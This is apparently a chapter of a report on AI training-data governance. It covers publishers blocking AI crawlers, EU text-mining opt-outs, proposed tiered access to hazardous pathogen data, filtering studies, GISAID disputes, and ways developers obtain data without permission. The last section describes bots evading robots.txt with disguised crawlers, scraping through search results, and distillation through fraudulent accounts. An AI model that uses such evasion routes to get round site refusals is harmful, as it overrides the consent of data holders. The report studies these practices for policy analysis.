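Zhao and Berman estimated that blocking AI crawlers reduced visits to newspapers by about 7% over the first six weeks, with similar results in each of three traffic datasets. They compared newspapers that blocked crawlers with others over the same weeks. If visits fell by 10% at a newspaper that blocked crawlers and by 3% at the others, they would attribute the difference of about 7% to blocking. One dataset recorded the browsing of human volunteers, so the decline probably included human visits, not just those of the blocked crawlers.

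The estimated loss is uncertain. In the dataset with the clearest result, the plausible range ran from under 1% to about 13%, and in the other two it included no loss. Over a longer period, the estimated loss became statistically insignificant after about 20 weeks. Zhao and Berman found the loss mainly among the 50 largest publishers, and none among those ranked 101 to 500.

Zhao and Berman ran sensible checks. When they assigned the blocking dates at random, they did not get as large a drop in the two tests that included the publishers that blocked, and 19 of those 24 publishers had changed nothing else in robots.txt at the time. Zhao and Berman's explanation for the drop is harder to accept. They suggest that chatbots mentioned these publishers less often, so fewer people thought of visiting them. But the chatbots in use during those six weeks had mostly learned from text collected earlier,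 which blocking could not remove. Only retrieval could have changed so quickly, and they acknowledge that chatbots sent publishers few visitors before May 2024.

Blocking AI crawlers probably did not protect large publishers' traffic, and some of them may have lost readers for a few months as a result. The study's main period ends before Google put AI-written summaries at the top of many search results. Publishers now risk more both by staying out of AI answers and by supplying content for them. *When Search Eats the Web* cites an estimate that Google's summaries reduced visits to affected Wikipedia articles by about 15%.

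Zhao and Berman point out that a publisher might accept a temporary loss to strengthen its position in licence negotiations. Some publishers in the study's sample removed their blocks in 2024.

### Legal force in the European Union

In the EU, a refusal in robots.txt can change what a developer may lawfully do. Copyright law generally requires permission to copy a work, and a developer has to copy works to train on them. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive makes an exception for text and data mining, which means using software to find patterns in large amounts of material. A developer may copy works it can lawfully access unless the rights holder has expressly reserved this use, in which case the developer needs a licence. For material published online, the reservation should be machine-readable.

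Article 3 contains a separate exception for scientific research by universities, museums and similar organisations, and rights holders cannot opt out of that one.

The legal effect of a reservation depends partly on its form. A German photographer sued LAION, a nonprofit that had downloaded one of his pictures in 2021 while assembling a dataset for AI training. The picture agency's terms of use forbade automated downloading, but only in ordinary prose. A Hamburg court suggested in 2024 that prose might be enough, since software can now understand it. In December 2025 the appeal court ruled that this reservation had not been machine-readable in 2021. A publisher that relies on its terms of service therefore risks a similar ruling, and adding a rule to robots.txt largely avoids that risk.

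The AI Act also gives regulators a role. Since August 2025, anyone who brings a new general-purpose model to the EU market has needed a policy for identifying and respecting these reservations. According to the Act's preamble, this applies wherever the training took place, but the preamble only guides interpretation and is not binding by itself. The Act also requires a summary of the training data. Under the European Commission's template, developers list the largest 10% of the web domains they scraped, by amount of content, which helps a major newspaper more than a small blog. From August 2026, the Commission could fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

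A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet these duties. Signatories promise that their crawlers will follow robots.txt and will not bypass paywalls. The code also encourages companies with search engines to make sure that refusing training does not harm a site's place in search, much like Cloudflare's fourth condition. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that did not sign still have to obey the Act.

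EU law therefore gives legal force to the promise behind Google-Extended, although a publisher still has to find out that a company broke it. Article 4 treats a publisher's silence as permission, which is what Springer complained about in the October draft. In the United States, courts are still deciding whether a developer breaks the law by ignoring a refusal.

### Payment and consent, but not safety

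Publishers have mostly used these controls to get paid. When Cloudflare introduced its first default block in 2025, it published a statement in which Roger Lynch, the chief executive of Condé Nast, looked forward to innovation "built on permission and partnership". Some news sites block every major AI crawler except the one run by a company that has bought a licence. Cloudflare's four conditions all concern consent and transparency, and an operator could meet them while training a model that helps people make weapons.

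No website or content delivery network seems to have made access depend on how safely a developer behaves, though the technology allows it. Because robots.txt can name individual crawlers, a group of newspapers could have refused xAI's until Grok stopped undressing people in photographs. Cloudflare could add a fifth condition to its list, such as outside testing for dangerous capabilities, and withdraw approval from companies that failed to meet it.

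The October standard is less suited to this, because its single refusal applies equally to careful and careless developers. The IETF lets sites object to a purpose, such as training, instead of a technology because search engines use AI throughout their systems. But a site that wanted to single out one developer would have to go back to naming crawlers.

It would also be difficult to judge whether a laboratory met a safety condition. Cloudflare can see whether a crawler obeys robots.txt but not whether a laboratory tests its models properly, so it would have to rely on someone else's assessment. Any loss of readers would fall on the sites, while the public as a whole would benefit, and few publishers would accept even a temporary 7% loss of traffic on those terms.

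EU law offers a more promising route. Once a publisher has reserved its rights, a developer needs a licence to train on the publisher's work, and that licence can include a safety requirement as well as a price. But a developer that disliked the requirement could do without one newspaper's archive. Publishers would have a better chance if they acted together and attached the requirement to current news, which AI companies need every day to answer questions.

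## Controlled access to hazardous biological data

Some biologists propose restricting access to a small class of measurements on viruses, so that fewer people can train an AI model to design a more dangerous virus. Their aim is safety, whereas publishers mostly want payment for their data.

Some biosecurity researchers worry more about biological models than about chatbots. A biological model works much like a language model, but it learns from DNA or protein sequences, which are long strings of chemical "letters", instead of text. Researchers use such models to design medicines and predict the effects of mutations. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of safeguards, notes that these models cannot assess a user's intent or refuse a request, so most of the protection has to come from outside the model. Academics also tend to publish their models for anyone to download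 and alter. Jassi Pannu, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, said in *Bioinfohazards*, an interview with The Cognitive Revolution, that this practice makes controls on the models look unworkable. Pannu and several colleagues therefore chose to work on the data instead.

### Why biology suits data control

The most worrying data is expensive to produce. A crawler can collect data on whether a mutation helps a virus escape antibodies only if a laboratory has done the experiment and published the result. Good biological datasets are scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures, according to *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), which summarises a chapter of a US National Academies report. Pannu guessed in the interview with The Cognitive Revolution that about 99% of biological data could stay fully open, and that the tightest controls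 would affect a few dozen laboratories at most. Nobody has counted, and there is little public information about what private laboratories produce.

Virus sequences are cheaper and far more plentiful, but laboratories send most of them to a few databases. The main ones are GISAID, which requires users to register, and GenBank, an open US database that exchanges records with partners in Europe and Japan.

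The people biologists want to stop also have fewer resources than the companies publishers face. Pannu is more concerned about small groups and individuals than about governments, and thinks a pandemic virus makes a poor weapon for a government because it would infect that government's own people. A large AI company denied a dataset could pay a laboratory to make a new one, but a lone extremist could not, so even a moderate replacement cost might be enough to stop such a person.

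### Five levels of data

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting data about viruses into five "biosecurity data levels" (BDLs). The name is modelled on laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales do not correspond.

| Level | What the data could teach a model | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below, which is most of biology | Anyone |
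| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Account holders, with logs and limits on bulk downloads |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive outside a host or avoid detection | People with a verified identity and a hardware key |
| BDL-3 | How viruses that infect humans spread, cause disease and evade immunity or medicines | People with approval for a particular use, working in a secure environment |
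| BDL-4 | What makes a potential pandemic virus worse than its natural form | People who pass screening first, in the same kind of environment with closer monitoring |

The levels rise with the amount of "functional" data, which links a virus's sequence to its behaviour. A sequence alone belongs in BDL-1. Bloomfield and colleagues reason that, because cells and bodies are so complicated, a model would struggle to learn from sequences alone how easily a virus spreads or how ill it makes people.

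Data in the top two levels would stay in a trusted research environment, a secure computing system that runs researchers' code on the data and releases only results that have passed a check. A team could train a model there, but could not take away the parameters of one trained on highly hazardous data. Ukraine has a similar arrangement for its drone videos, and England already uses such a system, OpenSAFELY, for research on patients' records. But these systems have mostly run statistical studies, and training a large model needs far more computing power. Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to fund a shared platform because small laboratories could not afford to build their own.

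An independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in biology, AI, security, law and ethics, would write the rules. Scientists would classify a project's data before collecting it, and a local or regional committee would check the classification by a fixed deadline. The board would review the most worrying experiments itself, and scientists could appeal to an independent body. The rules would bind laboratories with government grants and also private companies, which current US biosafety policy largely doesn't cover.

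They would apply only to new data. Laboratories have been publishing virus genomes for decades, and no board can recall the copies.

Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers have endorsed the framework, which seems to overstate their commitment. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, the researchers, who had met at a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering, endorsed data controls in general. The framework's five levels came later as a way to design those controls and were presented as preliminary.

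### Does a model without the data lack the ability?

When Fan and colleagues removed 8% of a collection of web text, other pages made up for the loss. Controlling access to hazardous biological data would be pointless if other data made up for it in the same way.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested data filtering with language models. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text, and filtered the text for some of them. The strict filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list of words associated with biological threats. This removed 8.4% of documents from the main stage of training and 9.4% from a shorter final stage that used more specialised text. For some models, a small classifier then reviewed the documents that the word list had caught in the final stage and cleared nearly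 half of them, so a word list alone is imprecise. Filtering took under 1% of the computation used for training.

O'Brien and colleagues then gave the models a public test of biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest of the four answers would score 46% on this test, so they discarded questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a version that didn't present the choices together. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores in other subjects did not decline overall. They still lacked most of the hazardous knowledge after further training on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, which is over ten times as much tampering as earlier safeguards had withstood.

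When their input included a passage containing the answer, filtered models could use it, much as unfiltered ones did. Filtering therefore offers little protection against documents that an AI agent can find on the web. The test also measured factual knowledge rather than laboratory skill, and the models were small compared with today's leading ones.

Two developers of biological models have left viral data out of training. Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the organisms with complex cells that include humans. It did badly on tasks involving human viruses, and Pannu, who worked on it, told The Cognitive Revolution that its performance was effectively random. But the team did not train a version that included those viruses, so nobody can say how much the exclusion reduced performance. The developers of ESM3, a protein model, trained versions with and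 without viral proteins, and the version without them was noticeably worse on virus-related benchmarks. The UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) reports that such filtering is effective and selective, but not necessarily durable.

When a developer excludes hazardous data from training, the data remains in public databases, where less careful developers can find it. Pannu told Axios that developers have no expert guidance on which data is risky and are making their best guess. Restricting new data before anyone publishes it would avoid both problems.

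These results support the proposal only indirectly. The data withheld from Evo 2 and ESM3 were sequences and proteins, which mostly belong in the lowest restricted level and are already public in enormous numbers. The controls could work best on functional data that laboratories have yet to produce, and none of these experiments shows how much a model loses without such data. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models use sequences alone to predict how well a virus will thrive, and say the levels will need revising if models can learn enough from sequences. In that case, the most important data would already be too widely available to control.

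General-purpose models may soon matter here too. Pannu told Axios in February 2026 that the concern was not about off-the-shelf chatbots. That November, Tu (2026) reported in *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 could predict the next building block in little-studied bacterial proteins better than every open protein model in the comparison. Other companies' leading chatbots showed no sign of this ability. The result concerns bacterial proteins, not viruses, and is not evidence of a dangerous skill. But it means that the developers who want biological databases now include at least one of the largest AI companies, which could afford to replace data it could not get.

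### Objections from open science

In March 2026, a University of Virginia researcher asked, *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* Scientists openly shared the first genome of the new virus on 10 January 2020. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were measuring how the virus attached to human cells. Moderna and BioNTech were using such results to choose vaccine designs before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March 2020. Much of that data might have fallen into BDL-3 or BDL-4.

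Bloomfield and colleagues anticipated this and would lift restrictions on any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. The objection is that somebody has to decide when an outbreak is significant. In January 2020, a panel would have had to decide while nobody knew the virus's reach, and the decision might have been needed before the panel had met.

A faster panel would solve only part of the problem. Pannu attributes the speed of vaccine design partly to years of earlier research on the first SARS virus, which had shown how important its "spike" protein was. The proposal would have restricted some of that research until the new outbreak began. Approved virologists could have used it before then, but a vaccine designer from another field might never have applied for access.

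Vaccine and drug developers need much of the data that worries biosecurity experts, since a record of which mutations defeat an antibody also helps in choosing a better antibody. *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) argues that AI's potential to expand the solutions deserves at least as much attention as its threats. Bloomfield and colleagues reply that legitimate researchers would still have access, and that shared standards could give them better data than they have now. Judd (2026), in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, likewise proposes managed access, partly because American biological data is scattered across incompatible systems. However, gathering hazardous data in one place would let a thief reach it all with a single break-in.

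Scientists also have reason to fear delay. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) already controls access to human genetic data, and Bloomfield and colleagues report that its committees can take months to decide on a request. Scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary or aimed at disfavoured lines of study, and appeals are difficult or impossible. Clear rules and fixed deadlines would help, provided the board has enough staff to meet them.

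In response to people who find the evidence thin, Pannu argues that the worst case is worth guarding against before it is certain, because experts have repeatedly failed to predict what AI models will be able to do. This argument is persuasive for BDL-4, where the harm could be enormous and the rules would affect few laboratories. It is much weaker for BDL-1, where thousands of scientists would need accounts to reach data similar to what is already public.

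### Controls on human genomes

The NIH restricts access to some databases to protect the privacy of the people whose data they contain. To apply, a scientist describes a project, an official at the scientist's institution signs the application, and a committee of NIH staff decides. Approved users promise not to pass on the data or try to identify the people in it. In April 2025 the NIH closed these databases to institutions in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela.

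A US Justice Department rule took effect the same month and covers private companies too. It restricts bulk transfers of Americans' sensitive data to the same six countries and to companies and people closely tied to them. For genomes, bulk means data on more than 100 people, compared with more than 10,000 for health records. Removing names does not exempt a dataset. To prevent resale through middlemen, an American company that sells such data to a buyer in any other foreign country must forbid the buyer to resell it to the six. The rule is the closest US law comes to the customer checks that Dagher wants data vendors to carry out.

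The rule exists to protect individual Americans from foreign governments, and its definition of human genomic data excludes pathogen data. A laboratory in Beijing therefore cannot get an American cancer patient's genome from the NIH, but it can download virus genomes from GenBank anonymously. The rule also does little to hold back Chinese medical AI, though that is not its purpose. China sequences many of its own citizens, and a model can learn from their genomes instead for most medical purposes.

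### GISAID

GISAID, a nonprofit based in Munich, shows what can happen when scientists depend on one holder for biological data. Scientists announced the initiative in 2006, during outbreaks of bird flu, and its database opened in 2008. Some of the affected countries were reluctant to share information about the virus. Their scientists feared that better-funded foreigners would publish first, and their governments feared that companies would use the data to make vaccines they couldn't afford. Indonesia temporarily stopped sending virus samples abroad.

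GISAID offered these countries conditions on data use that an open database does not impose. Anyone can use its data for free, but users must register by name and agree to credit the laboratories that supplied the data, make "best efforts" to collaborate with them, and not pass the data on.

Many countries accepted GISAID's conditions. Wadman (2021) reports in *Critics decry access, transparency issues with key trove of coronavirus sequences* that by March 2021 GISAID held more than 700,000 genomes of the COVID-19 virus from over 160 countries, far more than any other database. GISAID (2026) says that the average nation shares 90% of its sequences of the virus only there. This average counts every nation equally, so it does not mean that 90% of all sequences are exclusive to GISAID. But it suggests that most governments prefer sharing with conditions to sharing without them, and some might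 otherwise have shared nothing.

The same conditions gave GISAID a great deal of power over its users. A dozen scientists complained to Wadman about an opaque application process, unexplained interruptions, and angry phone calls or legal threats when they broke the rules against resharing.

One dispute concerned the origin of COVID-19. In early 2023, researchers outside China found sequences on GISAID that Chinese scientists had obtained from samples at the Huanan market in Wuhan, and published a report on signs of wildlife in samples that had tested positive for the virus. GISAID (2023) told the researchers by email that it had suspended their access while it investigated complaints. GISAID's *Data availability* (2023) said that the researchers had broken its terms by publishing while the Chinese scientists' own paper was under review, and that they had told those scientists of their plans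 but made no real effort to collaborate. Science Chronicle's *GISAID temporarily lifts ban on authors of Zenodo report* (2025) reports that GISAID restored their access a day after suspending it, as a "show of goodwill".

GISAID had a case for suspending the researchers under its own terms. Scientists in poorer countries have often seen others get the credit for their samples, and the terms were meant to prevent that. But GISAID suspended the researchers before finishing its investigation, and the public's interest in learning how a pandemic began was surely greater than one team's interest in publishing first.

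A longer dispute involves Nextstrain, a project that tracks how viruses evolve and spread. GISAID began supplying it with a regularly updated file of COVID-19 sequences in early 2020 and stopped on 1 October 2025. Bedford and Neher (2025) report in *Interruption to GISAID-based SARS-CoV-2 sequence analyses* that GISAID cited limited resources and said too few people were downloading the data packages Nextstrain produced from the file. They reply that the packages were a by-product and that the file's main purpose was to keep Nextstrain's public maps up to date. GISAID offered to run Nextstrain's software itself and hand over the results. Nextstrain declined because its methods change constantly and it wanted to keep its analyses independent.

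In January 2026, GISAID's *Facts surrounding data-related complaints* (2026) said that audits had found several recipients of special data feeds using them in ways they had not agreed to. In one case, GISAID (2026) wrote to an unnamed developer that it had traced a leak to the developer's feed, because distinctive data it had added to that feed had reached people who had no right to it. This technique, known as a canary token, identified a source that ordinary logs might have missed. Nextstrain and three other projects dispute GISAID's account in a joint response.

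Unlike its complaint about the leak, GISAID's complaint about Nextstrain was that demand for the packages was low. This is a weak reason for ending the feed, because running Nextstrain's software would also have taken staff time. People who lost a feed did keep their ordinary access, as GISAID points out. But Nextstrain (2025) quotes GISAID as saying that it gives access only to "natural persons, not groups", and an individual account is a poor substitute for an automatic feed that updates a public website.

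By February 2026 Nextstrain had given up hope of getting the feed back, according to *Joint response to GISAID regarding termination of SARS-CoV-2 data feeds* (Bedford and Neher, 2026). It still publishes weekly analyses using GenBank data, but they cover fewer countries. When Nextstrain announced its interruption, another tracking site, CoV-Spectrum, had also gone more than three weeks without an update. A news publisher that refuses an AI developer access to its articles rarely has this effect. GISAID could disrupt these sites because it controls new sequences that many governments send nowhere else.

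GISAID used that power against scientists who gave their names and mostly followed its rules. Its conditions protect the people who contribute data, and a registered user can download the genome of a dangerous virus as easily as that of a mild one. The case is therefore good evidence that a data holder can attract contributors by attaching conditions to its data, and that exclusion can hurt the people excluded, but not that exclusion stops misuse. It also suggests that a Pathogen Data Board would need a separate body to hear appeals, since GISAID wrote its terms, investigated breaches and chose the penalties.

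### Other fields

Few dangerous subjects other than biology depend so much on unpublished measurements. Nuclear weapons are one, and the United States has treated their design data as secret since 1946. But a bomb also needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which is much harder to obtain than data. Basic descriptions of chemical weapons have been in libraries for decades, so controls on new data would come too late for the best-known weapons.

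Controlling access to data looks even less suitable for computer security, because a developer can produce training data by having a model practise attacks on ordinary software. It also looks unsuitable for preventing fake nudes, because their makers need only photographs, and people post billions of those online.

Many measurements in medicine and materials science are expensive to make and held by few people or organizations. Controlling access to them can protect patients or earn money, but little of this data would help anyone cause a disaster. The case for controlling data on safety grounds therefore probably applies only to a small part of biology. It may weaken even there, because it depends on experiments being slow and expensive, and cheap automated laboratories would let more people produce the measurements themselves.

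## Obtaining data without permission

Withholding new virus measurements from public databases could work because nobody else has them. But most of the data that AI developers want is already on the web, in a library or inside another company's model, so a developer that is refused permission can often get it there. The table gives rough costs, excluding legal risk.

| Route | Main cost | Who can notice | Whose refusal it defeats |
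|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring robots.txt | Almost nothing | The site, from its logs | Sites that rely on robots.txt alone |
| Disguising the crawler | Engineers' time and rented internet addresses | The site, sometimes | Sites with no login or paywall |
| Scraping search results | $9 to $25 per 1,000 searches | The search engine | Sites that want search visitors |
| Using an old dataset | Storage | Almost nobody | Forums and publishers with long-public archives |
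| Using a web archive | Storage and time | The archive | Sites the archive has saved |
| Using a pirate library | Storage | Almost nobody before a lawsuit | Publishers of books and journals |
| Buying through a third party | The third party's fee | The holder, if it checks its customers | Databases and vendors that sell to others |
| Training on another model's outputs | Fees for using that model | The model's provider | The provider, and holders whose data shaped its model |
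| Making synthetic data | Computing power | Nobody | Suppliers of work that a program can mark, such as maths and code |

### Crawlers that ignore or evade robots.txt

TollBit publishes the most widely quoted figures on crawlers that ignore robots.txt. It monitors bots for publishers and helps them charge AI companies for access, so alarming figures benefit its business. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) reported that 13.26% of AI bots' requests bypassed robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, up from about 3.3% in late 2024. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* reported that the share had reached 30% by the last quarter of 2025, and 42% for ChatGPT-User, the bot that fetches a page when someone asks ChatGPT a question.

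Those figures do not mean that bots became nine times less obedient in a year, because TollBit divides by all requests and not just by requests to sites that refuse:

bypass rate = requests for disallowed pages ÷ all requests

The rate at which bots bypass robots.txt can rise even if their behaviour stays the same. A bot that never reads the file and makes 1,000 requests will bypass it 30 times if sites disallow 3% of the pages it wants, and 300 times if they disallow 30%. Many sites were tightening their rules in this period. The mix of bots was also changing. Digiday reports that training crawls fell by about 15% between the second and fourth quarters of 2025, while visits by retrieval bots rose by about 33%.

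The shift to retrieval matters because several companies say their retrieval bots need not obey robots.txt. According to PPC Land (2026), OpenAI and Perplexity hold that the file may not apply when a person has asked for the page, and OpenAI removed its earlier promise that ChatGPT-User would obey it in December 2025. Google took the same position in March 2026. Anthropic says that all three of its bots obey the file. TollBit counts any request for a disallowed page as a bypass, whatever the operator has promised, so much of its total reflects disagreement about what the file covers.

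For the first half of 2026, TollBit found that about 15% of identified page fetchers in Europe reached pages that sites disallowed. ChatGPT-User, ByteDance's Bytespider and Youbot each did so on nearly half of the European sites that named them. The 15% figure counts something different from the 30% figure, so it does not show an improvement.

Academic studies give a more favorable picture of the large companies' training crawlers. A study cited in *Is Misinformation More Open?* found that the major AI crawlers generally respect robots.txt. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* describes an experiment in which researchers put controlled versions of the file on their own servers, recorded which bots fetched and obeyed it, and found that compliance varied by type of bot. Neither the academics nor TollBit can say much about bots that hide their identity, which are presumably the least compliant.

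Sites can sometimes catch a disguised bot with a trap. In August 2025 Cloudflare set up new websites that no search engine had indexed, forbade all crawlers in robots.txt, and asked Perplexity about them. Perplexity described their contents. Cloudflare said that when a site blocked Perplexity's declared crawler, Perplexity fetched the page with another one that posed as an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity disputed this and said Cloudflare had confused its traffic with another company's.

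A developer can also hire a vendor to do the scraping. TollBit (2026) keeps an index of scraping vendors and says many do not follow robots.txt by default. Its chief executive, Toshit Panigrahi, told Digiday that most sites can use only one security provider, while an AI company can switch among dozens of scraping tools. Panigrahi has a product to sell, but the imbalance is real, because a publisher has to block every scraper a developer might use.

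### Scraping search results

A scraper can collect a site's text from search results without visiting the site. SerpApi, a company with about 42 staff, sends Google automated searches that look like ordinary users' searches, then sells the results. Its customers include Nvidia, Uber, Adobe and Perplexity, according to Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026). Search results mostly contain short extracts, so they are more useful for answering questions than for pre-training.

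Reddit cannot stop scrapers from copying its posts from Google's results without giving up its visitors from Google, but it found a way to detect the copying. According to its lawsuit against SerpApi and Perplexity, Reddit created a test post that only Google's search crawler could reach, and Perplexity could repeat its contents within hours. That is strong evidence that Perplexity's answers drew on Google's results, though it does not identify which scraper supplied them.

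Google says it spent millions of dollars building an anti-bot system called SearchGuard, and SerpApi got around it. MediaPost's *Google Battles SerpApi Over Scraping* reports Google's estimate that SerpApi sends it hundreds of millions of artificial searches a day. That estimate is hard to reconcile with SerpApi's revenue, which Novaknown gives as "a few million dollars". At $9 per thousand, even 200 million searches a day would earn SerpApi about $660 million a year. Perhaps one paid search generates many requests, or Google's count includes other scrapers.

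### Copies made before the refusal

Reddit's older posts are still available in copies of an archive made by Pushshift, a research project that collected public posts for years until Reddit cut off its access in 2023. Books3, a collection of about 197,000 pirated books, spread from 2020 as part of a free training dataset. A Danish anti-piracy group had the main copy taken down in 2023, but many developers already had copies.

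A site that wants to keep its pages from AI companies also has to block web archives, because the archives keep saving copies that the companies can take. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine lets anyone see how a page used to look. In August 2025 Reddit restricted it to little more than Reddit's home page, after saying that AI companies had taken posts from the archive. This protects new posts, but it also keeps them from everyone who uses the archive for history.

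Pirate libraries offer books and journal articles that their publishers never put on the open web. Anthropic downloaded more than seven million copies of books from such collections in 2021 and 2022. Meta discussed spending up to $100 million on licences, then used pirate libraries instead. Publishers had no logs that could have revealed these decisions, which came to light through lawsuits in which the companies had to hand over internal records.

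### Contractors, other models and synthetic data

Ross Intelligence, a start-up that was building a legal search engine, asked to license material from Westlaw, the legal database owned by Thomson Reuters. Thomson Reuters refused because Ross was a competitor. Ross then hired a contractor, LegalEase, which could use Westlaw.

According to the appeal court's opinion in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), LegalEase wrote about 25,000 memos, each pairing a legal question with four to six passages from judgments, labelled from "great" to "irrelevant". Its writers took many of the questions from Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of each point of law by Thomson Reuters' editors. Ross trained its system on the memos, so it did not have to use Westlaw itself.

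A vendor that checks its customers' identities would catch a buyer on a banned list, but LegalEase was a plausible user of a legal database. A vendor might have caught it only by limiting unusual use or asking whom the work was for.

Developers can also train a model on a stronger model's answers to thousands or millions of questions, a practice called distillation that is one step further removed from the original data. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. If the average answer was 1,000 tokens long and cost $15 per million tokens, the answers would have cost about $240,000. The 1,000-token average is only an assumption, and long coding sessions would cost several times more, but even then the total would be small compared with the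 $60 million a year that Google pays Reddit.

Anthropic could see the accounts and close them, but a doctor who wrote some of Claude's fine-tuning answers, or a publisher that licensed its archive to Anthropic, could not see them at all. Distillation passes on skills and commonly known facts better than exact wording, so it is a greater threat to someone who sells expert answers than to a novelist who doesn't want her sentences copied.

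Developers can generate synthetic data without an outside supplier, but it cannot replace measurements that no laboratory has taken. *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* warns that synthetic data could also undermine safety rules. Developers usually add safeguards late in training, so an earlier version of a model might produce dangerous material for training other models. A single developer outside the rules could supply such data to everyone else.

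### What US courts have decided

Some of these routes may be illegal in the United States, depending on how the developer obtains and uses the data. No single ruling settles the question, and several of the main cases are ongoing.

| Case | What the holder objects to | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bartz v. Anthropic | Training on books, and keeping pirated copies | Judge approved a $1.5 billion settlement in July 2026 |
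| Kadrey v. Meta | Training on pirated books | Meta won on training in June 2025; a claim about sharing pirated files remained |
| Thomson Reuters v. Ross | Training a rival search tool | Thomson Reuters won on appeal in September 2026 |
| X Corp. v. Bright Data | Scraping and selling public posts | Judge dismissed X's complaint in May 2024, with a chance to amend |
| Reddit v. Anthropic | Scraping posts for training | Back in state court since March 2026, with liability undecided |
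| Reddit v. SerpApi and Perplexity | Taking posts from Google's results | Mostly survived a motion to dismiss in July 2026, and continuing |
| Google v. SerpApi | Scraping search results | Dismissed twice, with leave to amend by 30 November 2026 |

#### Copyright and fair use

In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled separately on how Anthropic had used books and how it had obtained them. He found that training a model on the authors' books was fair use. Anthropic had also bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned the pages. He ruled that this was fair use too, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated books was not.

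That left Anthropic facing a trial over the pirated copies, and it settled. The Associated Press's *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports a payment of about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, and says authors or publishers had claimed 91% of them. Anthropic had downloaded far more files, but the settlement excluded duplicates and books without a timely US copyright registration. The first payments were due by 15 November, according to PayAuthors' *Bartz v. Anthropic settlement* (2026).

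If a new hardback costs $30, Anthropic paid a hundred times what it would have cost to buy each book, which gives other developers a good reason to buy. But this does little for an author who does not want to be in any model. Under Alsup's ruling, a developer can buy a second-hand copy, scan it and train on it without asking, and the author cannot prevent the sale by refusing to sign a licence.

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a suit by thirteen authors, but for very different reasons. Chhabria thought that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances, because a model can flood the market with works that compete with the originals. The authors lost because they offered almost no evidence of that harm, so better-prepared authors could win before a judge who agrees with Chhabria. Alsup had rejected the same idea, comparing it to a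 complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write would produce more rival books. Chhabria thought the comparison was poor because no child could produce competing books on the scale of a model.

The ruling for Thomson Reuters against Ross was the first by a US appeals court on whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. The court held that Ross had copied Westlaw's headnotes for a purpose highly similar to Westlaw's own, hoping to compete with it directly. Using a contractor, LegalEase, did not protect Ross, because Ross did not dispute on appeal that it was responsible for LegalEase's copying.

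Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, sides with rights holders and thinks the court's reasoning also applies to chatbots. Ross's system, though, found passages in existing judgments and did not write anything. Its makers also advertised it as a competitor to Westlaw, so the case is a better precedent for a news publisher whose readers now get the same facts from a chatbot than for a hobby forum. The ruling binds federal trial courts in only a few eastern states, and most of the large AI cases are in California and New York.

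Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) objects to the first half of the decision, which held that headnotes deserve copyright. When an idea can be expressed in only a few ways, copyright normally does not protect the wording, because protecting it would give someone control of the idea. A one-sentence summary of a legal rule comes close to being such a case. If courts protect these summaries, owners of other factual databases may also find it easier to refuse AI developers.

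#### Website terms

Platforms such as Reddit and X have particular difficulty using copyright against scrapers, because their users own most of the posts. They have turned to contract law instead. Their terms forbid scraping, and they argue that anyone who uses the site has accepted those terms.

Federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that protect much the same rights. Judge Alsup dismissed X's case against Bright Data, a data-collection company, largely on that ground. X had only a licence to its users' posts but was trying to control who could copy them, which would have given it a private copyright system.

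Judge Trina Thompson reached a different result in Reddit's suit against Anthropic. *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* (Rijo, 2026) reports that she found the claims belonged in California state court because they went beyond copying. They concerned how Anthropic had entered the site, the load on Reddit's servers and broken promises to users about privacy. The order decided only where the case would be heard, though Thompson did write that Reddit's user agreement bound Anthropic.

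The distinction is useful to platforms because fair use is a defence to copyright claims but not to breach of contract. It is less useful against a developer that gets Reddit's posts from an old archive, because that developer has not entered Reddit's site and may never have accepted its terms.

#### Digital locks

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which Congress wrote in 1998 with pirated DVDs and software in mind, also forbids breaking a digital lock on a copyrighted work. Damages start at $200 for each act, so a scraper that runs millions of searches could owe hundreds of millions of dollars.

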